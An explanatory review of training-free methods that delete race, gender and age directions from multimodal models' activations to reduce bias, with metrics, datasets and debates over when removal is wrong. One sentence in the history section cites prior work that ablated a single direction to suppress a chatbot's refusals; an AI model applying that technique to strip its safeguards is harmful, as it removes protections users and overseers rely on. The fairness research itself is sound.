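# Removing protected-attribute information from multimodal models at inference, without retraining

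## How models that read images and text represent race, gender and age

A multimodal model takes an image and text and replies with text. Such models often mention the race, gender, age or body type of a person in the image when the user asked about something else, and some of their answers change when only one of these traits changes. Researchers call these traits *protected attributes*. In this field they are always perceived attributes, because an annotator assigned them to a photograph or someone typed them into an image generator.

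The usual remedy is further training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. They estimate which part of the numbers the model computes from an input encodes the attribute, and delete that part each time the model runs (at *inference*). Most tests on models that write text have used open models with 3 to 12 billion weights, so claims about how well the deletion works apply to models of about that size.

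### Replies that change with the person in the picture

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the toxicity of models' replies changes with the race, gender or physical characteristics of the person in an image. It used 171,000 synthetic images, grouped into sets that each show one scene, such as a doctor in a hospital, and vary only two of those attributes. The team gave the images to five open models, and a sample of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with prompts such as a request for five keywords describing the person. No prompt mentioned race, gender or body type. The models produced more than 57 million replies. Software scored each reply for toxicity between 0 and 1, and the team subtracted the lowest score in each set from the highest.

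For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, a widely studied open model, the keyword prompt gave an average gap of 0.15 across sets that varied race and gender, and a gap of at least about 0.28 in the worst tenth of sets. Where body type and gender varied, the average was 0.21 and the worst tenth started at about 0.42. Most replies were harmless, and the large gaps came from a minority of sets. In all five open models, Black men and Black women accounted for 40 to 50% of the most toxic replies in the worst tenth of sets. They are two of the twelve race-gender groups, so an even spread would give them 17%. Images of obese people accounted for 60 to 80%, compared with 20% under an even spread.

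The bias a model shows depends a good deal on the type of question. When Howard and colleagues asked for numerical ratings of job performance or desirability as a candidate, the models mostly gave the same numbers regardless of race or gender, and only obese people scored consistently lower. GPT-4o had smaller toxicity gaps than the open models, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. It refused 4 to 6% of the time for images of obese people, about five times its rate for the other body types and ages.

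A multimodal model contains an ordinary language model, so some of this bias could have been there before the model was trained on images. The team ran each language model by itself, replacing the image with a sentence naming the person's attributes and occupation. Each multimodal model's toxicity gaps correlated with those of its language model, at between 0.50 and 0.77. Three of the five multimodal models, the two LLaVA-1.5 models and the related BakLLaVA, had larger gaps than their language models in every comparison. InstructBLIP was roughly level with its language model, and LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest of the five, mostly had smaller gaps. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) cites the larger gaps as a general fact about multimodal models, which overstates the findings. The comparison is also uneven, because the language models were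 told the attribute in words while the multimodal models had to infer it from an image. Naming a person's race outright may well trigger caution that a picture does not.

Still, the image itself seems to contribute to bias. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) reports that models use the image differently for different groups even when the question is neutral. Finding where this happens requires tracing how the model processes an image.

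### From an image to a sentence

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, whose simple design many later models share. A user might give LLaVA a photograph of a nurse and type "Describe this person."

1. **Vision encoder.** The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. The encoder, a network called CLIP that learned to match images with captions, computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Such a list is a *vector*.
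2. **Projector.** A small two-layer network converts each of these vectors into a longer one, of 5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version. That is the length the language model uses for words. The results are the *visual tokens*.
3. **Language model.** The typed question becomes a sequence of text tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. The software places the visual tokens and text tokens in one sequence, and that sequence passes through the language model's layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version.
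4. **Next-token probabilities.** The final layer's vector at the last position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete.

The sizes come from *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), *X-LLaVA* (2024) and *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the sequence of steps. A model mentions gender unprompted when, at the last step, it gives "woman" or "she" a high probability where "person" or "nurse" would do.

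The projector finishes before the question enters the model, so, as *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, the prompt's wording cannot affect its output. An edit at that point changes the visual tokens in the same way whether the user wants a description of the room or has a good reason to ask how old the patient looks.

LLaVA's training also gives some reason to expect its visual tokens to contain information about gender and age. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages. The first trains only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, to produce visual tokens from which the language model can reconstruct image captions. Captions often include phrases like "an old man", so a projector that discarded age and gender would do worse at this task. The second stage trains the projector and the language model together on instructions and answers.

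Newer models vary how they pass image information to the language model. InternVL3.5 merges each block of four visual tokens into one, passing on 256 tokens for a single view of the image. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision feeds image information into the language model at successive layers instead of all at the start, which Ratzlaff and colleagues suspect makes the model harder to edit.

### Activations and the residual stream

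The vector that a layer computes for one token is an *activation*. Each layer of the language model takes in the previous activation and adds to it twice. In the notation of Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, slightly simplified, layer $i$ computes

$$m_i = h_{i-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{i-1})), \qquad h_i = m_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(m_i)).$$

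$h_{i-1}$ is the activation entering layer $i$, and $h_i$ is the activation leaving it. *Attn* is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and *FFN* is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Norm* rescales its input. Attention and the feed-forward network add to the activation without overwriting it, so the activation at layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*.

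Information about a face that a visual token carries into the language model stays in that token's residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. After an edit removes that information, a later layer can add it back by attending to another token that still holds it.

### Gender as a direction

If an activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper. A hundred activations from images of men and a hundred from otherwise identical images of women might then form two clouds. An arrow of length 1 pointing from the center of the men's cloud toward the center of the women's is an *attribute direction*. A point's position along the arrow indicates gender, and its position at right angles to the arrow reflects everything else, such as the scrubs, the corridor and the pose.

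Suppose the gender direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and one activation is $h = (5, 5)$. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives $h \cdot d = 3 + 4 = 7$, so the activation lies 7 units along the gender direction. It splits into $7d = (4.2, 5.6)$ and a remainder of $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $d$. Deleting the gender part, called *ablation*, leaves only the remainder. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for many directions, but the arithmetic is the same.

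*Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. This assumption has to be extended for race, because one direction cannot separate five or six categories. Sun and colleagues use a *subspace* spanned by several directions, one fewer than the number of categories.

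The assumption that an attribute lies along a direction has decent support for gender. If it holds, a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, should be able to detect the attribute. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported gender classification above 95% for every race category in a set of face images, and the classifiers it tested included a linear one. Gender information is also present inside the language model. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, trained a similar classifier, known as a *probe*, on visual tokens from 200 images of people whose gender was clear. It was right 97% of the time at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. For age and race, An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of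 Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, identified units in image encoders, including LLaVA-1.5's, that are active for nearly every image of one group but for a smaller share of images of the others.

A successful probe shows only that the attribute is present. Whether it does harm depends on what later layers do with it, as a different sort of model makes clear. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, studied a vision encoder that highlights whatever part of an image a text prompt names. They showed it grids of two men and two women. Without text guidance its strongest highlight fell on a woman 54.5% of the time, close to even, although the encoder does represent gender. With the prompt "the person" the figure dropped to 15.4%. The skew came from the added layers that connect text to image. (Azizi and colleagues call this text guidance "steering".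 In work on language models the word means changing the activations directly, and that is the sense that matters for attribute removal.)

A better test is to change the activation and check whether the answer changes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B this way on images of faceless workers whose gender nobody could determine. They derived a gender direction from the model's own vectors for words such as "woman" and "man", removed it from the visual tokens at layer 16, and made the model guess male or female. Guesses of "female" fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. The counts are small, with 20 images per occupation (the drop for nurses was from 13 to 6), but the direction clearly affected the model's answers.

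Deleting the gender direction pushed the model's guesses about nurses towards "male", already its default for most occupations, rather than to an even split. Since these images showed no visible gender, the direction must have carried associations with things like scrubs, a classroom or perhaps a colour. In a separate test by the same team, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal in the activations. A "gender direction" can therefore hold stereotypes about clothes and jobs along with a person's perceived gender, and deleting it removes some of both.

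Protected-attribute information is also spread unevenly through the model. Sun and colleagues argue that it is concentrated in the small fraction of visual tokens that cover faces or clothing, and that background tokens carry almost none. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that male associations persisted or grew through the layers towards the output, whereas female associations peaked partway through and then weakened. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from the original training.

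### What "training-free" means

A method is *training-free* if the model's weights stay fixed and nothing else is optimised iteratively. One such method runs the model on two groups of inputs and subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's. Another, by Sun and colleagues, obtains a subspace from a standard matrix decomposition.

Training-free methods still need data and involve choices. For their first paper, Ratzlaff and colleagues generated biased text from about 1,000 images, compared 32 candidate directions on five held-out examples, and kept the one that worked best.

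Some methods only narrowly qualify as working without retraining, or may not qualify at all. Several find the attribute by fitting a small classifier, which takes labelled examples and a little training but leaves the multimodal model unchanged. An and colleagues go further and learn part of the edit, which strictly counts as training. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses each activation as a large set of units of which few are active at once, and then switch off the units tied to gender, age or race. PARzero, one of two methods in the second paper by Ratzlaff and colleagues, adjusts the visual tokens with a single step of the kind that training repeats many thousands of times. It narrowly qualifies because it takes only one step, but it does require computing gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the tokens) for each image.

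### Where the method came from

Work on removing gender from a model's representations predates multimodal chatbots. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In vectors learned from Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" roughly matched the differences between "king" and "queen" and between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They identified a gender subspace and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", while leaving it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "father". Their method could use a word list to decide which words to leave unchanged, but visual tokens come with no such list.

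Between 2020 and 2023, researchers working on *concept erasure* treated removing a concept from a fixed set of vectors as a mathematical problem in its own right, and developed the methods INLP, R-LACE and LEACE. Meanwhile, other researchers were steering language models as they ran. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from pretrained language models in 2022, Turner and colleagues built one from a single pair of contrasting prompts in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues deleted one direction to suppress a chatbot's refusals in 2024. In October 2024, Ratzlaff and colleagues applied Arditi's technique to LLaVA-1.5, targeting perceived race and physical appearance instead of refusal. Their second paper added age, gender and the model Llama-3.2, and they presented it as the first demonstration that steering can reduce bias in multimodal models that generate text.

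## Deciding which behaviour to change and how to measure it

Researchers use "bias" to mean at least three things: unprompted references to a protected attribute (*mentions*), different answers about people who differ only in that attribute (*outcome gaps*), and the presence of the attribute in the activations. Ablation acts on the activations, but the people who apply it usually want fewer mentions or smaller gaps. Ratzlaff and colleagues judge their methods mainly by mentions, and Sun and colleagues judge theirs by outcome gaps. Both teams call the result debiasing, although a 50% reduction in mentions is not evidence that gaps have changed.

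### How mentions, gaps and activations come apart

Suppose a model writes "he" for every doctor, whoever is in the picture. It mentions gender in every reply, but its answers are the same for men and women, so there is no outcome gap. It also need not have inferred gender from the image, because a learned association between "doctor" and "he" is enough to produce the word.

Outcome gaps are easy to find even when models don't mention the protected attribute. Sun and colleagues showed four open models pictures of men and women as nurses and asked for each person's occupation in one word. Answers such as "nurse" and "doctor" don't state gender, but the rate of "nurse" answers differed between men and women by 40 to 63 percentage points. A gap can arise even when the model does not represent the attribute. If a dataset's photographs of one group are darker or blurrier, the model will make more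 mistakes about that group for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Counterfactual images, such as the matched sets that Howard and colleagues used, are meant to rule this out.

The attribute can also be present in the activations without affecting a given answer. Sun and colleagues tested two LLaVA-1.6 models, which named a person's perceived race correctly for 66% and 73% of images, compared with 20% for guessing among five categories. Neither model showed a racial gap when asked which of two versions of the same person had the higher income. This is limited evidence of fairness, because a model that always picks the first picture would also show no gap if every pair appears in both orders. Both models did show racial gaps on multiple-choice questions about salary and education, so finding no gap on one question does not mean there will be none on another.

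*Melange* (2026), a benchmark of 12,640 scenarios with generated images, measures perception separately from fairness on a larger scale. The models tested identified the attribute that varied between images 90 to 95% of the time when choosing between two options. Fairness scores stayed the same when they included only cases where a model had shown that it perceived the attribute.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, doubt that deleting an attribute from the activations is an efficient way to change a model's answers, because bias in the activations does not always match bias in the answers. This objection would not hold if an edit made the activations for two counterfactual images identical, since the model's answers would then have to be identical too. Real edits fall well short of that, so the behaviour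 itself needs measuring.

### Counting mentions

Ratzlaff and colleagues count mentions in replies to five open-ended prompts taken from Howard and colleagues. The prompts ask for a detailed description of the image, a story to go with it, a backstory for the character, five keywords about the person, and a self-description written as if the model were the person shown. The word "unprompted" doesn't fit mentions in the self-description well, because most people describing themselves in as much detail as possible would include their age and gender.

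The simpler of their two counts starts from a list of attribute words, such as "black" and "white". Software finds every pair of words that begins with one of them, and a person marks the frequent pairs as relevant ("black woman") or irrelevant ("black coat"). In their first paper, Ratzlaff and colleagues checked the most frequent 50% of pairs this way. Counting only the confirmed pairs misses some mentions, while counting everything except the rejected pairs includes false ones. Anyone can inspect the list, but the count misses any phrasing not on it.

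The team also had GPT-4o read each reply and return the number of mentions together with the exact words. Its instructions ask for explicit references to the attribute and include two worked examples, which in practice set the definition. In the gender examples that Ratzlaff and colleagues published, the sentence "He is probably thinking of his wife" contains three mentions: "He", "his" and "wife". "Grandma" counts as a mention of age, and "healthy-looking" as a mention of body type. By this standard a reply avoids gender only if it sticks to "they" or "the person" throughout, which is a good deal more than most people would ask of a tactful description. (The published gender prompt also pairs these examples with the instruction for age. This is probably a slip in the supplement, but if the code contains it too, the gender counts are less reliable.)

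Counting mentions by word pairs and by GPT-4o gives very different results. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the FACET photo dataset, Ratzlaff and colleagues report 635 race mentions per 1,000 replies by word pairs and 21 by GPT-4o. For gender on another dataset, DA-COCO, GPT-4o gives the higher count, 2,689 against 617 by word pairs (a reply can contain several mentions). Pronouns probably explain most of the gender difference, and leftover phrases about black or white objects may explain the race difference. A mention rate therefore means little unless the counting method is known, and rates can be safely compared only when they come from the same method.

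*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a way to correct such counts, called design-based supervised learning (DSL). People label a random sample of the replies, and the machine's errors on that sample serve to correct the total. For reply $i$, the corrected count is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i).$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the machine's count and $y_i$ the human one. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the reply and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that reply for labelling. Suppose GPT-4o counts 400 mentions in 1,000 replies. People label 100 randomly chosen replies and find that GPT-4o overcounted by 10 mentions in total. The sample is a tenth of the replies, so the estimated overcount for the whole set is 100 and the corrected total is 400 − 100 = 300.

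If the human labels are correct, DSL gives the right answer on average even with a poor machine judge, though the estimate is noisier. Ratzlaff and colleagues applied it to race mentions in their first paper, and acknowledge that their own perspectives shaped what they counted as a mention. The margin of error on their estimated reduction was ±29 percentage points with DSL, compared with ±7 for GPT-4o alone. The wider margin is more reliable because the narrower one doesn't account for GPT-4o's systematic mistakes. Their second and much larger paper reports only the two uncorrected counts.

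An overall mention rate doesn't show which people the model labels by race. In an image set with equal numbers of Black and white people, a model that mentions race in half of its replies for each group has the same overall rate as one that mentions it for every Black person and never for a white person. Only the second model treats white as the default, and detecting this requires a separate rate for each group.

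### Measuring outcome gaps

Ratzlaff and colleagues do compare groups on one other measure, the tone of the text. They score the sentiment of each reply from −1 to 1 with VADER, a word-list tool, and treat a score of −0.05 or below as negative. They count negative replies per 1,000 for each perceived race and report the variance and range of those counts.

Other measures use questions with a fixed set of answers. Sun and colleagues ask multiple-choice questions about the salary or education of the person pictured, and compare how often the model chooses each option for each race. The comparison uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two groups whose answers follow the distributions $P$ and $Q$,

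$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2},$$

where $k$ runs over the answer options. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If a model picks "high salary" over "low salary" for 60% of one group and 40% of another, the divergence is about 0.020, or 20 on the scale of thousandths that Sun and colleagues use. Their four models scored between 9 and 27 before any edit, so this example gives a rough idea of the size. The measure does not indicate which group gets the better answers.

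Their nurse/doctor test uses a simpler formula:

$$\left|\,P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{man}) - P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman})\,\right|.$$

All four baseline values are multiples of 0.025, which is consistent with a test of 40 images per gender. One changed answer would then move the gap by 2.5 points. A model that labelled everyone a doctor would have a gap of 0, the best possible score, so the gap has to be read alongside accuracy.

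Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, address a subtler problem, which arises on averaging over many occupations. Their models choose between people, for instance when a user asks which person in a picture is the doctor. A choice is *pro-stereotypical* if it follows the stereotype for that occupation (only the man is the doctor) and *anti-stereotypical* if it goes against it (only the woman is). For each occupation $o$ they compute

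$$\Delta(o) = \Pr[\text{pro}] - \Pr[\text{anti}],$$

and they combine these values in two ways:

$$\text{Per-Occupation Bias} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}} |\Delta(o)|, \qquad \text{Stereotype Gap} = \sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}} \Pr[o]\,\Delta(o).$$

$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of occupations, and $\Pr[o]$ is the share of test cases that concern occupation $o$.

Suppose a model prefers men for every job and is tested on equal numbers of doctors and nurses. Among doctors, it makes the pro-stereotypical choice 70% of the time and the anti-stereotypical one 30%, so $\Delta = +40$ points. Among nurses, a preference for men goes against the stereotype, and $\Delta = -40$ points. The Stereotype Gap is $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times (-40) = 0$, while the Per-Occupation Bias is $(40 + 40)/2 = 40\%$. The model disadvantages women in both occupations, but only the Per-Occupation Bias shows this.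 Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore warn against using the Stereotype Gap to measure bias, and report it only to show which way a model leans overall.

Like every measure that averages absolute values, Per-Occupation Bias also has a weakness, which is that chance differences never cancel out. If a perfectly fair model's result for each image were a coin toss, it would score about 18% on average with 20 images per occupation. Small tests make fair models look biased, so a reduction towards zero is only meaningful relative to the score a fair model would get by chance on a test of the same size.

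Three further benchmarks have their own scores, which Xiao and colleagues describe:

- **GenderBias-VL** offers two occupations and compares the probability of an answer across a pair of counterfactual images. In one example, a model gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for the original image and 77% for the version with the other gender, a bias of 16 points before rounding.
- **ModSCAN** asks which of several faces fits a word, and averages how far each race's share lies from an even split. For "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 chose Black faces 39% of the time and white faces 12%, where an even split among four races would be 25%.
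- **VisBias** asks for free descriptions of men and women in the same occupation, then compares how often stereotyped words appear and how positive the text is.

A small gap on any of these measures can still hide a serious problem. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested models on hiring, legal and healthcare questions. They point out that when harmful answers are rare, a few percentage points can mean a several-fold difference. If a model labels 1% of one group and 4% of another as a threat, the gap is only 3 points, but the second group gets the label four times as often. A model with no gap may also treat every group badly. Khazaie and colleagues therefore also score whether a model declines to answer when the image cannot support an answer. The weakest model they tested failed to decline on 99% of such questions.

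This criticism applies to the salary questions. Nobody can tell someone's salary from their face, so a model should say so, but one that guesses salaries with the same frequencies for every race gets a perfect Jensen-Shannon score.

### The image sets

Seven image sets supply most of the evidence.

| Image set | Size | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | 171,000 images | Synthetic | Descriptions given to the image generator (race, gender, age, body type) |
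| DA-COCO | about 28,000 images of people | Real photographs | Annotators (skin tone, gender) |
| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 annotations | Real photographs | Expert annotators (13 attributes, 52 types of person) |
| REFLECT/FOCUS | 480 images | Real photographs with edited faces | The dataset's makers (five races, two genders) |
| GenderBias-VL | 10 occupation pairs, the most biased ones, in Xiao and colleagues' tests | Synthetic | Gender set when generating each pair |
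| ModSCAN | Three kinds of question: occupations, descriptors, persona traits | Real photographs from UTKFace | Race labels from UTKFace |
| VisBias | 700 images, seven occupations | Real photographs | The benchmark's own gender labels |

Published tests often use only part of a dataset. Ratzlaff and colleagues evaluated race on 1,096 DA-COCO images and used about 10,000 image-prompt pairs for each attribute in SocialCounterfactuals. They also treated DA-COCO's annotations as perceived race, although the annotators recorded skin tone.

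Synthetic image sets can be large and closely controlled, but they carry the image generator's stereotypes. In *Melange*, models predicted the intended religion correctly 85% of the time, even though religion is not visible in a face, because the generator had added headwear and other markers. A test on such images partly measures how models respond to the clothes. Ordinary photographs avoid the generator's stereotypes but lack matched versions of the same person, so differences in setting or picture quality can be mistaken for bias.

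REFLECT/FOCUS compromises by starting from real photographs and changing only the face, which produces ten versions of each of 48 people (eight in each of six occupations). This gives good control, but the set is small. Sun and colleagues use these images to estimate their attribute subspace, and ask the salary and income questions about images from SocialCounterfactuals.

### When removing the attribute is wrong

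All the measures above give a model a better score when it ignores the attribute. That suits a model that screens job applicants, but not one asked how old the person in a photograph looks. Ratzlaff and colleagues accept that mentioning an attribute is not always undesirable. Sun and colleagues advise operators to weaken the edit or switch it off for requested descriptions and clinical documentation, because at full strength it greatly reduces the model's ability to report the attribute.

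When a model describes a scene for a blind user, the right behaviour can change from one question to the next. Monteiro Paes and colleagues open with an example in which a visually impaired user asks a model to find the doctor in the room, and the model points to the man because he is a man. Gender should not influence that choice. But if the user then asks what the doctor looks like, in order to describe her to a colleague, the answer should include that she is a woman of about sixty, since any sighted person would see that at a glance.

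In clinical work, a protected attribute can be both relevant and hazardous. Many notes should include a patient's age and sex. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which medical models that ignored race were worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that considered it. But healthcare is one of the two areas where Khazaie and colleagues found the worst failures to abstain, with models inferring things such as illness from a face. Recording a patient's apparent age is different from inferring a disease from it, but an edit that deletes age prevents both.

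Wang and colleagues argue from cases like these that fairness sometimes requires a model to notice group differences, an ability they call *difference awareness*. US law has applied the compulsory draft only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. A shop that bans headwear may forbid one job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for another's hijab. A multimodal model asked about photographs of the two applicants would have to recognise the hijab as religious dress. The team reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 used equal treatment of groups as the standard.

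Their own benchmark has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they do not. Every question offers two groups and a "no difference" option. Let $A$ be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the correct group, and $N$ the number of those questions it answers. Let $F$ be the number of times it singles out a group on questions of the second kind, where it should not. Then

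$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

A model that always answers "no difference" gets a DiffAware of 0, but one that always reports a difference can score well on DiffAware and lower on CtxtAware. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or higher on the older benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on these two measures.

The result most relevant to attribute removal is that prompting three of the larger models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. After the instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither gender was. Pushing a model to ignore groups can therefore make it wrong about facts, though the experiment does not show that ablation has the same effect, because the models were text-only and nobody edited their activations. *BioPro* (2025) extends the argument to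 gender in multimodal models and proposes selective mitigation instead of blanket removal.

Half of the benchmark depends on disputed value judgements, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit from underrepresented groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging the eight parts into one score. They also stress that treating groups differently in the wrong setting is discrimination. The factual half is harder to dismiss and is enough to show that ignoring an attribute is not always fair.

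Defenders of removal reply that an operator can turn the edit on or off for each task, removing race information when a model ranks applicants and keeping it when the same model describes a photograph. Ratzlaff and colleagues proposed this use in their first paper, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues count it as an advantage over retraining, which fixes one notion of fairness in the model. The reply seems right for a tool with a single job, because the operator knows in advance whether the attribute matters.

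A general-purpose assistant has no such advance knowledge, so something has to decide for each request whether group membership should matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer some evidence that models could decide this themselves. They had ten text models, from 4 billion parameters to trillions, make that judgement before answering each question. This gave a better DiffAware score than four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that models often can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. The procedure is still far from reliable, because some mistakes moved from the answer to the earlier judgement, and supplying the correct judgement did not always improve the answer.

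A switch also applies to a whole request, and some requests need the edit on for one part and off for another. A doctor might upload a photograph of a patient and ask for a description and an estimate of the patient's pain level. The description should include age and sex, while the pain estimate should not depend on race. An operator could remove race and keep age and sex, provided the edit separates them cleanly. But if the doctor also asks for a note on how a rash appears on dark skin, the model needs information about skin tone, which is very close to the information about race that the edit removes for the pain estimate.

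## Finding the attribute in the model's activations

Whether an edit can remove race without also removing skin tone depends on which direction it deletes. Researchers estimate that direction from examples, and the estimate includes any systematic difference between the examples, even one they did not intend to remove.

The most common method finds a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations of two groups of inputs. Versions of this method differ mainly in the number of examples contrasted and in the layer and token position used, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). For protected attributes, the content of the two groups matters more than these choices. Ratzlaff and colleagues contrast questions about race with questions about other things, while Sun and colleagues contrast faces of different races. Both teams say they have located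 a protected attribute, but their procedures can find quite different directions.

### PAR: questions about race against ordinary prompts

PAR looks for the direction in which activations move when the model is about to mention a protected attribute. For race, it works as follows:

1. An image generator, FLUX.1-dev, produces 256 images of people in everyday scenes, such as riding a bicycle along a country road. The generator's prompt asks for a colour photo of someone facing the camera.
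2. The model receives each image with the question "What is the race of the person in the image".
3. The model also receives 256 ordinary image-prompt pairs from LLaVA-Instruct-80K, a set of instructions for training LLaVA. The team leaves out pairs that involve protected attributes.
4. For each input the model generates one token, and the software records the activation at layer 18 of the language model.
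5. The software averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

$$a = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{race}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{256}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ordinary}}} h(x), \qquad d = \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

$h(x)$ is the layer-18 activation for input $x$, and $d$ is the attribute direction. For the other attributes, the question is about gender, age or body type. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that short "What" questions worked better than longer ones or requests to "describe", possibly because a longer reply mixes several directions.

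Finding each attribute takes only 512 short runs of the model, done once. Nobody has to label the people in the images, because the question brings up race.

The paper is inconsistent about where the images come from. Its supplement describes purpose-made FLUX images that are separate from the test sets. But the main text mentions using part of SocialCounterfactuals, which is also a test set, and a table lists 256 training samples for each of the three test sets. If the supplement is right, the direction had to transfer to unfamiliar images, which makes any success more impressive.

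The 2024 version used more data and chose the layer more crudely. According to its table of settings, Ratzlaff and colleagues took 500 images for race and 1,000 for physical appearance from SocialCounterfactuals, along with 2,000 ordinary pairs. They drew one candidate direction from each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model and judged the results on the five held-out examples by hand.

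Five examples are too few to rank 32 candidate directions. If each direction had an even chance of visibly improving any given reply, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of improving all five, so on average one candidate would get a perfect score by luck. The team tested the selected direction on thousands of other images, so this weak selection does not inflate the reported results, but the chosen layer may be far from the best one.

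In the later paper, the team chose layer 18 after another small check. They report that a layer near the middle worked best, but they don't show a full comparison, citing limited resources. The best layer may well differ between models. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimated each layer's contribution to gender bias by replacing its activations. In LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder's layers contributed little, but in its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, they contributed almost as much as the early language layers. In a model that compresses the image with a Q-Former module, the language layers contributed most when the prompt mentioned an occupation, and the vision layers could contribute most when it did not.

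### What else differs between PAR's two groups

Ideally, PAR's two groups would differ only in whether race comes up. They actually differ in several ways at once.

| | Race group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The same short question every time | Varied instructions |
| Subject | A person facing the camera | Whatever the photograph shows |
| Image style | Output of one image generator | Photographs |
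| Next token | Usually the start of an answer about race | Almost anything else |

The difference of means includes all of these, but it may contain very little about which race the model detects. For example, if activations had only two numbers, the first could measure how close the model is to naming a race, and the second could measure which race it detects, with +3 for Black and −3 for white. When asked about race, the model has activations of (10, 3) for images of Black people and (10, −3) for images of white people. If the group contains equal numbers of each, its mean is (10, 0). The ordinary prompts average (0, 0), so the difference is (10, 0), which lies entirely along the first axis. Deleting that direction stops the model from naming a race but leaves the +3 and −3 unchanged.

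Averaging over races cancels the differences between them. Ratzlaff and colleagues do not report the racial mix of their FLUX images, so the cancellation may be incomplete, but nothing in the procedure is designed to preserve those differences. This is fine for reducing mentions, and the second paper presents its direction as the model's propensity to mention an attribute. The abstract of the first paper also describes models that avoid "even representing them internally", but a contrast between questions gives no reason to expect that protected attributes will no longer be represented.

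What a model encodes about an image does not always match what it is about to write. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four multimodal models on more than 800 images of workers of unclear gender and found that the models often answered "male" despite carrying a female association internally.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a direction that encoded almost only the model's upcoming answer. They studied a small text model that recognised valid inferences nearly perfectly but never recognised a contradiction. They subtracted its mean activation on failures from its mean on successes and added the resulting vector while the model ran. This appeared to fix the problem on contradictions. But successes almost always coincided with the answer "contradiction" and failures with "entailment", so the vector mainly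 pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". When they applied it to valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called many of them contradictions.

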